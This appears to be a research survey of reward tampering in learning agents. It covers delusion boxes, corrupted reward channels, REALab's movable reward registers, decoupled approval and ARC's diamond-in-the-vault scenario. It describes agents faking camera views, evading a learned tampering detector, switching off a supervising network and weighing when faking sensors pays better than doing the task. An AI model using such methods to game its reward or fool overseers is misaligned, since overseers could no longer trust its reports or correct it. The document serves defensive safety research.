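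Losing a clear view is a weak deterrent on this board. There is only one diamond, so an agent that sees clearly can get a reward of at most 1 per step, whereas a full set of fakes gives 4. The agent could also look around first, remember where the goal area is, and then tape up the pictures. The deterrent would be stronger in a task where the agent has to keep reacting to what it sees.

A separate camera for the reward function removes even this deterrent, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger.

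The two cameras also have different places in the diagram. Every chain of arrows from the agent's own camera to the reward now runs through the agent's actions, so the only reason to influence that camera is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) illustrates the distinction with a fitness tracker, where changing the tracker's firmware is useful for the information it yields, while changing a person's physical activity is useful directly. The diamond robot would therefore have a reason to keep its own lens clean and a reason to put pictures over the other one.

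A human overseer is also a separate observer. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a human and an AI assistant who want the same outcome but have different observations, and only the human knows exactly what she wants. An action by the assistant counts as interference if another available action would have the same effects on the world and the reward but give the human a strictly more informative observation. One observation is strictly more informative than another if discarding detail or adding noise can turn the first into the second, but not the second into the first.

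Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant with no goals of its own must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human also plays optimally. The assistant can communicate something only it knows through what it hides. It may also hide information to learn a short-sighted human's preferences from the choice she then makes, or to make a decision easier for a human who errs more when she knows more. So a blocked view does not by itself prove that the agent is seeking a false reward.

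Their results also show that a good observer needs to know the assistant's policy. With that knowledge, the human can form accurate probabilities about the world even while the assistant interferes, although she will be less certain. The reward function on the board does not take the agent's policy into account and treats its picture as accurate.

### Paying for the whole history

Because a lock leaves some influence over θ, Everitt and colleagues propose changing how the reward depends on the observations. *Agent Incentives* gives a simpler example. A system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks may have an incentive to change its users' opinions, for example by making them more emotional and therefore more predictable. The designer can instead reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the users' original preferences. Changing users' opinions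 then has no effect on the reward. The system still has an incentive to maximise predicted clicks, so the method depends on the model leaving out the effects of earlier posts.

One option for the diamond task is a *history-based* reward function, which receives every action and observation so far instead of only the latest picture. Everitt and colleagues claim that some such function avoids the problem whenever a deterministic policy exists that reliably performs the task. A deterministic policy always picks the same action after the same history, so the reward function can compare each recorded action with the one the reliable policy would have taken, and stop giving reward at the first difference. On the board, it rewards an agent that steps up, pushes the diamond to the right and stops, while an agent that detours to the special tile loses the reward.

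Nobody would want to build this function, because a designer who can specify the right action after every history could install that policy directly and skip the learning. Designers want a function that detects when a task is finished and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to finish it.

A less rigid function could reconstruct the agent's position from its recorded moves, count its visits to the special tile and subtract the fakes from the picture. This would work on the board because the designer knows which tile adds pictures and how many. It wouldn't work against a form of tampering that she hasn't thought of, because she wouldn't know what to subtract.

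The condition in the claim can also fail. In random or unfamiliar surroundings, a policy can perform the task reliably only if the observations carry some information about the task. If cut glass and diamond give the same readings on all the robot's sensors, no policy based on its history will reliably bring diamonds, and a reward function with the same history cannot be used to check whether the robot brought them.

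A longer record also does not protect the reward function itself. Once the agent has installed a new function, the old one can no longer be used to withhold reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine history-based reward with a separate method for that problem, such as having the agent judge its plans by the current reward function.

### Paying for beliefs

Belief-based reward goes back to Hibbard's model-based utility functions, which score the model of the environment that the agent has inferred from its actions and observations.

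Hibbard took the idea from introspection. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight and silent. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, so he judged them to be reasonably happy. Watching a film would replace much of what he saw, but it wouldn't change his opinion of the dogs, because he would treat the film as make-believe.

He supports the argument with two small worked examples. In the simpler one, a variable s in the environment is true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. At each step the agent guesses what s will be at the next step, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if not. The agent also has a delusion box, which it can use to replace its observation of s with whatever it chooses.

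With the box off, the agent can guess correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box permanently on, the agent loses track of s and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. This result depends on the utility function comparing the guess with s. If it compared the guess with the observation instead, the agent could set the box to repeat its last guess and score 1 every time.

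The agent has to learn that s and its observation of s are different things, and it can learn this by experimenting with the box. When it overrides the observation for a step or two and then stops, the earlier value comes back. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so an accurate model needs a separate variable for it.

The other example has three hidden variables that follow a regular pattern, with a 1 percent chance of departing from it at each step. The agent's utility depends on a variable that it never observes and has to infer from the other two. Here too it keeps the box off, because its estimates would get worse without fresh observations.

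Hibbard generalizes from these cases that an agent with this kind of utility function does better when it has sharper probabilities about the world, and that it needs accurate observations to sharpen them. He presents this as a demonstration by example and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also notes that an agent that has learned an accurate model of a fully deterministic environment is an exception, because it can predict everything without observing it. Turning on the delusion box would then neither help nor harm the agent.

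The same reasoning applies to the taped lens. Let p be the agent's probability that a certain tile holds a real diamond. If the lens is clear and the camera accurate, seeing a diamond there raises p to 1. If the agent has covered the tile with a picture, it will see a diamond whether or not one is present, and Bayes' rule gives

p·1 / (p·1 + (1 − p)·1) = p.

Taping pictures to the lens doesn't change the agent's belief about the diamond, so it doesn't change a reward computed from that belief. An agent that tapes up four pictures and leaves the diamond alone would get 0 per step instead of 4. This works only if the agent's beliefs depend on its past actions as well as its observations, so that it can take into account that it put the pictures there.

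A causal diagram could not have established this result. The diagram admits an incentive to tamper because a chain of arrows still runs from the taping through the observation and the belief to the reward. The incentive disappears only when the numerical values are included, because an agent that knows about the picture gives it no weight as evidence.

### What the beliefs must contain

Belief-based reward works only if the agent's beliefs track the real diamonds. Everitt and colleagues consider a model trained to predict the agent's future observations. Representing the diamonds' positions can improve this model's predictions only if those positions might affect a later observation.

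The board meets this condition because the lens starts out clean and trying to add a fifth picture clears it again. A real diamond behind the tape can therefore affect what the agent sees later, so a good predictive model will keep track of it. If the agent had glued the pictures on permanently, real diamonds behind them could not affect any future observation. The model could then omit them and still predict perfectly, in which case the reward function would have no diamonds to count in the beliefs.

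The agent's observations don't have to be informative all the time. A designer can reward the agent only when its beliefs make it clear that the task is complete, which gives it a reason to go and look. But this doesn't help if no action would show the agent whether it had succeeded.

The reward function must also read the beliefs correctly. A simple program may store a belief as a list of probabilities with labels that a person can understand, but a neural network may store it as a long list of unlabelled numbers. If the reward function misreads some belief states, the agent can gain by getting itself into those states. It would then collect reward for diamonds that it knows are not there.

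Hibbard's approach faces the same difficulty. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function can only describe what to look for in that model. If the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent must find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and something that corresponds to his health. It may find no match, or several. Hibbard expects designers of agents for the physical world to know enough to write workable descriptions, but accepts that the approach fails for arbitrary environments.

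In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes that the method requires an accurate model, but he doesn't think this counts much against it. He argues that agents with bad models will have accidents more mundane than wireheading, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This is a fair reply for ordinary mistakes, but it is less reassuring when the reward function assigns the wrong reward to an accurate belief, because the agent then has a reason to seek the error out.

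A utility function over states can also reward delusion. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors, so a function can score each state by what the sensors would report in it. In an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent with this function would set its sensors to the maximum, although its utility is formally about the world. They therefore require the function to ignore the part of the state that describes the self-delusion. An agent with a taped lens correctly believes that its view contains four pictures of diamonds, and a reward function must not count that belief as a belief about real diamonds.

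### When the model changes

Beliefs come from a predictive model, and the agent might change that model or learn a new one. Everitt and colleagues show how this can change the agent's goal. In their example, there are two possible states of the world, and the agent is 90 percent confident that the world is in state 1. One model stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1), while another lists the states in the opposite order and stores it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function gives more reward when the first number is high, replacing one model with the other reverses what the agent tries to achieve, although nothing in the world has changed.

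How an agent responds to this depends on how it plans. An agent that anticipates how a different model would change its later choices may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model, so that those choices serve its present aims. This goal is useful against accidents and outside interference, but it could also lead the agent to resist further training. The agent would accept a new model if someone adjusted the reward function to match.

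Another kind of agent plans as if its present model would guide all its future actions. It has no instrumental goal to influence the model, so it will not resist training or corrupt the model to produce agreeable beliefs. It also has no reason to protect the model from damage.

Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is private to the agent, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If an overseer decided how much freedom to allow the robot by inspecting its model, the robot could gain by changing what she would find.

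Continued training is a problem even if the agent does not tamper with its model, because a reward function that read the old beliefs correctly may misread the new ones. Hibbard similarly expects a working agent to keep learning, and notes that the match between "John Smith" and part of its model may change as the agent learns. Designers could stop training and freeze the model, but then the agent could not correct its mistakes about unfamiliar surroundings.

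Everitt and colleagues combine the two protections by giving the agent the reward R(Bₜ; θᴿₖ), where Bₜ is a predicted belief at a future step t and θᴿₖ is the reward rule in force at the current step k. Under their assumptions, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with the rule or its inputs. They also assume that the agent has well-defined channels for its actions and observations, and they leave open how to write a reward function that describes the right task.

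### Reward as evidence about value

All these designs need someone to write a reward function that can interpret histories or beliefs. Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning* avoids this by treating reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. A worked example in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* shows why the design allows only actions for which the predicted reward matches the deserved one.

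A chess-playing agent can bring about a neutral position or lose the game. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function u₁, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to u₂, under which losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can also jam its reward sensor so that the sensor always reports 1.

Suppose the agent loses on purpose with a jammed sensor, so that it receives a reward of 1 in a lost position. Only u₂ gives a lost position the value 1, so the agent will conclude that u₂ is correct and that losing was right. This plan has an expected value of 1, while a neutral position with a working sensor has a value of 0, so the agent prefers to lose and fake the evidence that it was supposed to.

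This holds beyond the example. After receiving reward r in state s, the agent keeps only those utility functions that assign exactly r to s. It estimates the state's value by averaging over those functions, so the estimate always equals r. Without a further restriction, an agent that learns values from reward behaves just like one that maximises reward.

The matching test covers every reward and every state that an action might lead to. The plan to lose with a jammed sensor fails this test because the sensor is certain to report 1, but under the agent's current beliefs about the two utility functions, a lost position is worth 1 with a probability of only 1/3. Losing with a working sensor passes, but its expected value is (2/3)·(−1) + (1/3)·1 = −1/3, which is worse than a neutral position.

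Everitt and Hutter explain the principle with the example of a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not make a person more confident that there is milk, although seeing the milk may. If she opens the door while holding a picture of milk in front of her eyes, she has decided in advance what she will see. The test rules out such actions without requiring the designer to list them.

They also tried the method in a toy simulation with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor settings: honest, inverted, stuck at the minimum reward of −3, and stuck at the maximum of 3. A reward-maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent worked out its prior over ten candidate utility functions from two states where its designers knew the sensor was honest. Under most parameter settings, every action that passed the test led to a state with an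 honest sensor.

The designers of a real agent would also need such honest examples, and a set of candidate utility functions that includes a suitable one. If the candidates include a function that values high sensor readings for their own sake, no reward will count as evidence against it. The theory also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter do not know how well it works if the two predictions agree only approximately.

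The method has a further gap when pictures are taped to the lens. The agent must infer which utility function would assign reward r to state s, which assumes that it can recognise s. This assumption holds in the chess example, where tampering corrupts the report of who won but leaves the board visible. On the grid, the pictures hide the diamonds themselves, so an agent that learned its values from reward would still need beliefs that track the diamonds it cannot see.

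## Simulated agents whose reward signal can be corrupted

An agent can collect undeserved reward without touching its sensor, by going to a place where the sensor gives wrong readings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and makes it report the maximum reward. Locking the sensor's casing would stop the robot from rewiring the sensor, but not from short-circuiting it in the shower.

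### True reward and observed reward

The paper models such cases as a *corrupt-reward decision process*. As with the self-delusion function described earlier, the agent may receive a different reward from the one a state deserves. Each of the finitely many states s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1 and an observed reward

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

Here Cₛ is the corruption function for state s. It returns the true reward in an ordinary state, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

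The agent cannot alter Cₛ. It affects its reward only by choosing which states to visit, so the sensor in this model already cannot be rewired. To protect the robot, the designer would have to know in advance that the shower was a problem and waterproof the sensor.

An agent that sees only the observed reward R̂ cannot work out the true reward Ṙ without further assumptions. Suppose a robot can stand in a left room or a right room, and its sensor reads 1 in the left room and 0 in the right. These readings could be correct, or the left room could really be worth 0 and the right room 1, with the sensor flipping the reward in both. The robot gets the same readings either way, so it cannot learn which is true, however much experience or intelligence it has.

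| What the robot does for 100 steps | True reward, honest world | True reward, inverted world | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the left room | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stays in the right room | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Spends half its time in each | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The loss in the last column is the *regret*, which is how much less true reward the robot earned than the best policy for that world would have. The robot's totals in the two worlds always add up to 100, so it cannot bring its worst-case regret below 50. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with an inverted one, as in the example.

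Designers usually know more than this. They may be sure that the sensor works in certain safe states, such as the laboratory where they built the robot, and that it fails in at most q of the others. In some worlds that satisfy these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward still has an average loss per step that approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states outside the safe set. With ten such states, the loss approaches 0.9 out of a possible 1.

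An agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. It learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot check a suspicious reading against anything else. After exploring, it settles on the reading it considers the best sign of a high true reward, and in some environments that reading comes from a corrupt state. Value reinforcement learning, described in the previous section, needs uncorrupted examples for the same reason.

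### Comparing reports from different places

With decoupled feedback, an agent in state s may receive a report R̂ₛ(s′) about the reward of another state s′, so it can check reports from different states against each other. In the example of the two rooms, suppose the robot knows that at most one room corrupts the reports it receives there. In both rooms, it hears that the left room is worth 0 and the right room 1. If either value were wrong, both rooms would have to be corrupt, so the robot can trust the reports.

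A robot without decoupled feedback would learn about each room only while in it. Given the same readings, it could rule out only one of the four possibilities, that both readings are wrong. Both rooms might still be worth 0, or both worth 1, with one faulty reading in either case.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if it can get a report of each state's reward from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, at most q reports can be wrong, so the majority is right. With one corrupt state, three reports are always enough. If the agent then aims for true reward, its average loss per step shrinks to zero.

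The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it always knows which state it is in, and that the corruption stays the same over time. It also assumes that an uncorrupted state gives only correct reports, whether about itself or other states, and this condition matters most for sensory tampering. A short circuit in the shower meets it, because the fault garbles whatever the robot hears only while the robot is there. A supervisor with a mistaken opinion of the shower would violate it, because she would give the same wrong report wherever the robot was.

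A photograph of diamonds in the goal area doesn't fit the model well either. If the supervisor judges the area from a camera picture, the photograph misleads her wherever the robot is, including in the laboratory. The model can represent this by treating "in the laboratory, with a photograph in the goal area" as a separate, corrupt state. But then the laboratory is safe only if the robot has put up no photographs, and the reports that make up a majority may all come from the same deceived supervisor. The paper leaves open what happens when the agent can influence the corruption function, and mentions the delusion box as an example.

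Some ways of teaching an agent are better than others at giving it feedback about states other than the one it is in. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives no such feedback, because the agent observes each state's reward only while in that state. Stories about good and bad conduct can describe almost any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere, although the agent might still find a state where every story it hears is about its own greatness. A person back in the laboratory can carefully evaluate situations the agent has been in. Learning from a human's actions is a borderline case, because each action provides information only about states the agent could soon reach from its current state.

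### What the 2017 experiments tested

The paper's experiments tested *quantilisation*, a less demanding remedy, instead of decoupled feedback. In quantilisation, the agent explores, lists the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and picks one at random to stay in. This helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, a suitable threshold keeps the average loss per step to about 0.06.

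The test world was a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave an observed and true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The comparison agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. One took the action with the highest estimate 90 percent of the time, and the other, a "softmax" agent, chose more randomly. Each result is an average over 100 runs of a million steps.

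| Agent | Observed reward, one goal tile | True reward, one goal tile | True reward, four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. It gave up a true reward of 0.9 for an observed reward only 0.1 higher, and extra goal tiles made no difference. The quantilising agent did far better with four goal tiles, but its results varied widely because each run's outcome depended on which tile the agent happened to pick. With one goal tile and a threshold of 0.8, only that tile and the corrupt one qualify. An even draw between them would give a true reward of about 0.45, so the true reward of 0.05 suggests that the agent did not draw evenly in these runs.

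### Tomatoes and a bucket

In the corrupt-tile experiment, only the reward is false, and the agent still knows exactly where it is. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes a task in which the observation is false, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Its reward depends on how the tomatoes look, so using the bucket raises the reward while the plants stay dry. The bucket works much like the pictures taped to the lens in the previous section.

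The collection trains agents on one reward function and evaluates them on another. Kumar and colleagues object that it is unclear how an agent that learns only from the first could come to maximise the second, and the no-free-lunch theorem supports this objection. An agent rewarded only for tomatoes that look watered has no evidence that the goal is anything else. A fair test of a remedy must therefore let the designer choose what feedback the agent gets.

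Researchers still use the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it in a set of gridworlds for language-model agents, and counts maximising the visible reward without achieving the true objective as a safety failure.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

REALab, the platform that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind, gives the designer this choice. An agent walks around a simulated three-dimensional world with ordinary physics and collects apples. The feedback is in *registers*, which are physical objects in the same rooms as the apples, and there is no separate reward channel.

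The main type of register stores a number as the distance along one axis between a base block and an offset block. To store a reward of 1, the simulator puts the offset block one unit from the base block's starting position. If the agent pushes the offset block, it falsifies only one reading, because the simulator repositions that block when it stores the next reward. If the agent pushes the base block 20 units away from the offset block, every later reading is 20 too high.

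In REALab, the agent cannot edit the rule that computes the feedback. In the standard set-up, this rule reads the agent's score from one register and writes the reward to another, and the agent can tamper with both registers. The agent's view of the room stays accurate, so REALab tests interference with the reward signal but not with the agent's observations.

The main task, Unlock Door, has small apples worth 1 each and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. Standing on a sensor opens the door, and taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. A standard reinforcement learner ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried the blocks to new positions. Moving the blocks produced false rewards far larger than anything the apples could provide.

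### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses REALab to test a form of decoupled feedback. The feedback is a supervisor's *approval* of an action, a score that takes the action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent can prefer the action with the highest approval at each step without planning ahead. Under *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It performs one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer. The two actions may be the same.

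A small example from the paper shows why this works. The supervisor gives honest work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. An agent that always asks for a score on the action it performs sees 1 for honest work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If the agent instead uses decoupled approval and currently chooses each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 points to the scores for both actions. Honest work still scores higher, with an average of 6 compared with 5 for tampering.

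*Policy gradients* is a method that makes each action more or less likely according to its feedback. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this method, corruption does not change the expected learning step if it adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about.

For Q-learning, independent draws are not enough. As the policy drifts towards tampering, the agent both tampers and asks about tampering more often, so it collects most of its scores for tampering while scores are inflated. Giving more weight to answers about actions that the agent rarely asks about corrects for this. In the two-action example, 98 of 100 runs with this correction favoured honest work more than 80 percent of the time. Only 15 runs did so without it, and none did with ordinary approval.

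In the Unlock Door results, an episode counts as tampering if the stored feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
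| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row learned from true rewards that it could not influence, so it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. It still disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes, presumably by bumping into them. The policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval disturbed them no more often. The averages cover 5,000 episodes but only two training runs for most agents, and the tampering rate of the standard agents varied by 20 percent between runs.

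Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling, because an agent that does not plan ahead has no reason to cross a room to reach a register. The approval agents gathered apples until they came close to a block, threw or carried it to raise their next score, and then went back to gathering. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

The learned detector shows the risk of relying on monitoring. It was a neural network that recognised tampering, and when it was confident, it lowered the reward and ended the episode. It missed no tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen before. But an agent that trained against it eventually learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. That agent tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

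### What decoupled approval takes for granted

The approval scores came from a neural network that had learned the task from true rewards in a version of the world without registers. A human supervisor would know less and make mistakes. She would also have to judge actions the agent never took, which is harder than judging results.

The supervisor also needs an accurate view of the situation. The mathematical model allows the supervisor's answer to be corrupted but assumes that what she sees is correct. In the approval experiments, Kumar and colleagues passed the agent's observation directly to the approving network, because a pair of blocks can store only one number at a time. Decoupled approval therefore still relied on a protected observation channel.

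A photograph in front of the supervisor's camera would probably break the main assumption too. If it showed a goal area full of diamonds, she would approve highly of stopping work and see little point in fetching another, so the corruption would depend on which action the agent asked about. Uesato and colleagues describe a particularly troublesome kind of action, which raises the score only for questions about itself. They accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect the method would still work if such actions were unlikely enough at each step of learning.

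### How many false reports a learner can tolerate

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, preprint, November 2026) calculates how much false feedback does harm in a small simulated world, which may be useful to designers who cannot exclude such feedback. A few people in this world become thirsty and ask for water. A "child" agent can serve them or earn reward from a task of its own, and a "mother" network supervises the child's early training.

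The child learns an acceptability score for each action. The score should be 1 if the action does no harm, 0.2 if it lets a request go unanswered past its deadline, and 0 if it gives someone poisoned water. The child may take only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring actions if none does. Its own reward does not affect how the score is trained. The training labels depend on what actually happens to the person, which a witness, such as the mother or a sensor, makes observable.

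Now let a fraction f of the training signal come from another source, which gives the label λ regardless of what happened. If the correct label is ℓ, the score settles at

(1 − f)·ℓ + f·λ.

If the other source always reports that everything is fine, λ = 1. The score for a missed deadline is then 0.2 + 0.8f, which reaches 0.5 at the limit f = 0.375. The score for poisoned water is f, so the limit is f = 0.5. A trained network matched both limits to within 0.003.

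The theorem assumes that the witness is right. If a sensor reported 40 percent of missed deadlines as harmless, the same arithmetic suggests that the average label would be 0.52 and the child would learn that missing a deadline is acceptable. The calculation also assumes that f is fixed. An agent that could influence which reports entered its training might push f past the limit, so these figures are not a safety margin against tampering.

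In a further test, Balogh trained the child until its scores were accurate, removed the mother and then mixed in the false source while the child kept learning. At f = 0.35 the rule held for all 1,500 updates. At f = 0.40 it began to permit a harmful action after 27 updates, and at f = 0.55 after 11. Wrong choices took another 129 to 535 updates to exceed one in a thousand, because the child first had to discover the newly permitted action. Someone watching only the child's behaviour would not have noticed the change in the rule during that time.

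The mother, who supervises the child, can also be a weak point. In one version, the child has a switch that disables her. The child gains by using it if the reward for serving someone is less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task. With rewards of 3 for serving and 6 for the child's own task, all five simulated children often switched her off when she responded to mistakes by ending the child's turn, despite the limit on harmful actions.

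### Tampering routes that designers put there

The designers of these worlds deliberately included the corrupt tile, the bucket and the movable registers. The experiments can show whether a learner exploits such a flaw when doing so increases the reward it receives, and whether a change to the feedback stops it. How often similar flaws occur in real workplaces, and whether an agent would find one that nobody had planned, are outside what these experiments can show.

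The 78 percent figure depends on the layout as well as the learning method. So do the rates for the approval agents, which tampered only when apples brought them close to a register block. An agent can complete the REALab tasks without knowing that the registers exist. In several experiments, Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples, because agents did not explore enough to discover tampering when the blocks were too far away.

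Agents may find ways to tamper more easily in real tasks than in REALab. A personal assistant has to learn how its user reacts in order to be useful, and it could use the same knowledge to influence her ratings. Kumar and colleagues therefore consider REALab a valid but incomplete test. A method that fails there deserves great suspicion, but one that succeeds may still fail where there are more ways to tamper.

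With language-model agents, the designer's description of the world can also reveal the route. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) avoids this in its gridworlds by telling agents how the grid works but nothing about safety or hidden rewards. In one gridworld, an object gives 5 points of visible reward and then makes 90 percent of the agent's later actions random. The instructions call it an "item", so the agent has to learn from experience what it does. But the designers placed the item on the direct path to the goal, where the agent was very likely to encounter it.

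## The diamond in the vault: hardened sensors and several measurements

Decoupled approval assumes that the supervisor has an accurate view of the situation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a supervisor who must rely only on a camera picture. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

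In the thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors, locks and machinery. The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

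Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge only the predicted footage. One plan might stop a thief at the door. Another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a glass copy, or make the camera repeat old footage. If the predicted footage is the same, the plans get the same rating, and the search won't favour the one that keeps the diamond.

### Making tampering harder than the task

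One proposal is to harden the sensors until faking the picture is more difficult than protecting the diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers this as a fallback. Engineers would install many redundant sensors, study how each could fail, and have people try to defeat them.

The proposal depends on whether faking the picture reduces the agent's net reward more than guarding the diamond does. Let R be the reward for a good picture, G the reduction from guarding, and F the reduction from faking. If both plans are certain to work, guarding yields R − G and faking yields R − F. The agent guards the diamond only if G is less than F, however large R is. In the following example, R is 100.

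| Situation | Cost of guarding, G | Cost of faking, F | Guarding earns | Faking earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur thieves, ordinary camera | 10 | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Amateur thieves, hardened sensors | 10 | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| Professional thieves, hardened sensors | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Amateur thieves, but the agent discovers a flaw in the sensors | 8 | 6 | 92 | 94 |

Hardening works in the second row. In the third row, the task is harder but the sensors are only as difficult to fake as before. This is a general problem, because the difficulty of producing a false picture depends mostly on the sensors, while the difficulty of achieving the real result depends on the task. The diamond starts out in the vault, but if the agent has to cure a disease or build a factory, G may be enormous from the beginning.

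Greater ability doesn't necessarily make the agent tamper. If it halved both F and G in the second row, guarding would still be easier, with G at 5 and F at 20. The danger is that ability could reduce F faster than G, for example if the agent discovers a flaw the engineers missed.

The agent has even more reason to choose a fake when guarding the diamond might fail. Suppose guarding reduces its reward by 10 and works only half the time. Guarding then earns an average of 50 − 10 = 40. A fake that is certain to work but reduces the reward by 40 earns 100 − 40 = 60, so it is the better plan even though the deduction is four times as large.

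ARC also considers the weaker aim of making the sensors so robust that nobody could fool them by accident. Suppose a planner tries a million random plans and picks one at random from those with a good predicted picture. If 1,000 of the plans keep the diamond and one fakes the picture, the chance of picking the fake is about 0.1 percent. If the task becomes so hard that only one plan keeps the diamond, the chance rises to 50 percent. A planner that does better than random search might have to aim at tampering to find a plan that fakes the picture, and ARC hopes this aim would be detectable even if the predictor could not tell the outcomes apart. But a planner might propose plans with a good predicted picture without distinguishing those that keep the diamond from those that fake the picture.

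Hardening the sensors could be quite effective against tampering. Other AI systems could help design the sensors and look for weaknesses. The overseers can also reject a recorded plan without being certain that it involves tampering, if it contains anything odd that the agent could have avoided, such as building a second machine to do part of the work.

ARC worries mainly that safety would depend on the defenders staying ahead of an agent that still had a reason to tamper. If engineers repair each weakness as they find it, the system may work well for years and then fail suddenly. Christiano and colleagues likewise recommend installing many independent sensors, but don't want to depend on them against an AI that searches for plans to fool people.

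### When more sensors help

Suppose the agent attacks five cameras separately, and each attack has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. In the remaining 83 percent of cases, some cameras show the diamond and others show an empty pedestal, so the overseers know that something is wrong.

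These figures hold only if the attacks are independent. If all five cameras send their footage to the same recorder, and the agent has a 5 percent chance of taking over the recorder, attacking it is about 20 times as likely to succeed as attacking the cameras one at a time. The five false pictures would also match. Connecting a sixth camera to the same recorder would not reduce the 5 percent chance.

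Separate recorders would not help against a convincing glass copy on the pedestal, because every camera would work correctly and still show a diamond. Different kinds of sensor are more useful. With a scale under the pedestal, the copy must also have the right weight, and a probe that measures how well the stone conducts heat would detect glass. Each additional property measured makes a suitable fake harder to find.

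However, all these readings eventually become data in a computer. ARC points out that if a "sensor reading" means whatever ends up in a particular dataset, an agent that controls the data centre can choose every reading at once. So extra sensors help to the extent that the agent has to defeat each one separately. To judge this, a designer has to check what the sensors share, including their power supply, software and the scene in front of them.

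Keeping some sensors secret could also help, because the agent would not know what else it had to fake. This works only until the agent notices the sensors or infers their likely locations from its overseers' past behaviour.

### A secret inside the diamond

A participant in a forum discussion of the vault suggested using cryptography. Engineers would put a small, light-powered tag containing a secret key inside the diamond. A laser would send the tag a stream of new challenges, and the tag would answer with flashes that the camera records. Each answer would be a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the tag has the key without revealing it. Old footage would be useless to the agent because it would contain answers to old challenges.

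To fake the picture, the agent would have to extract the key, move the tag or redirect its signals, and do so between two frames of a high-speed camera. Another suggestion was tamper-proof hardware that destroys its key when it detects a disturbance, so that the agent could not open the tag and copy the key.

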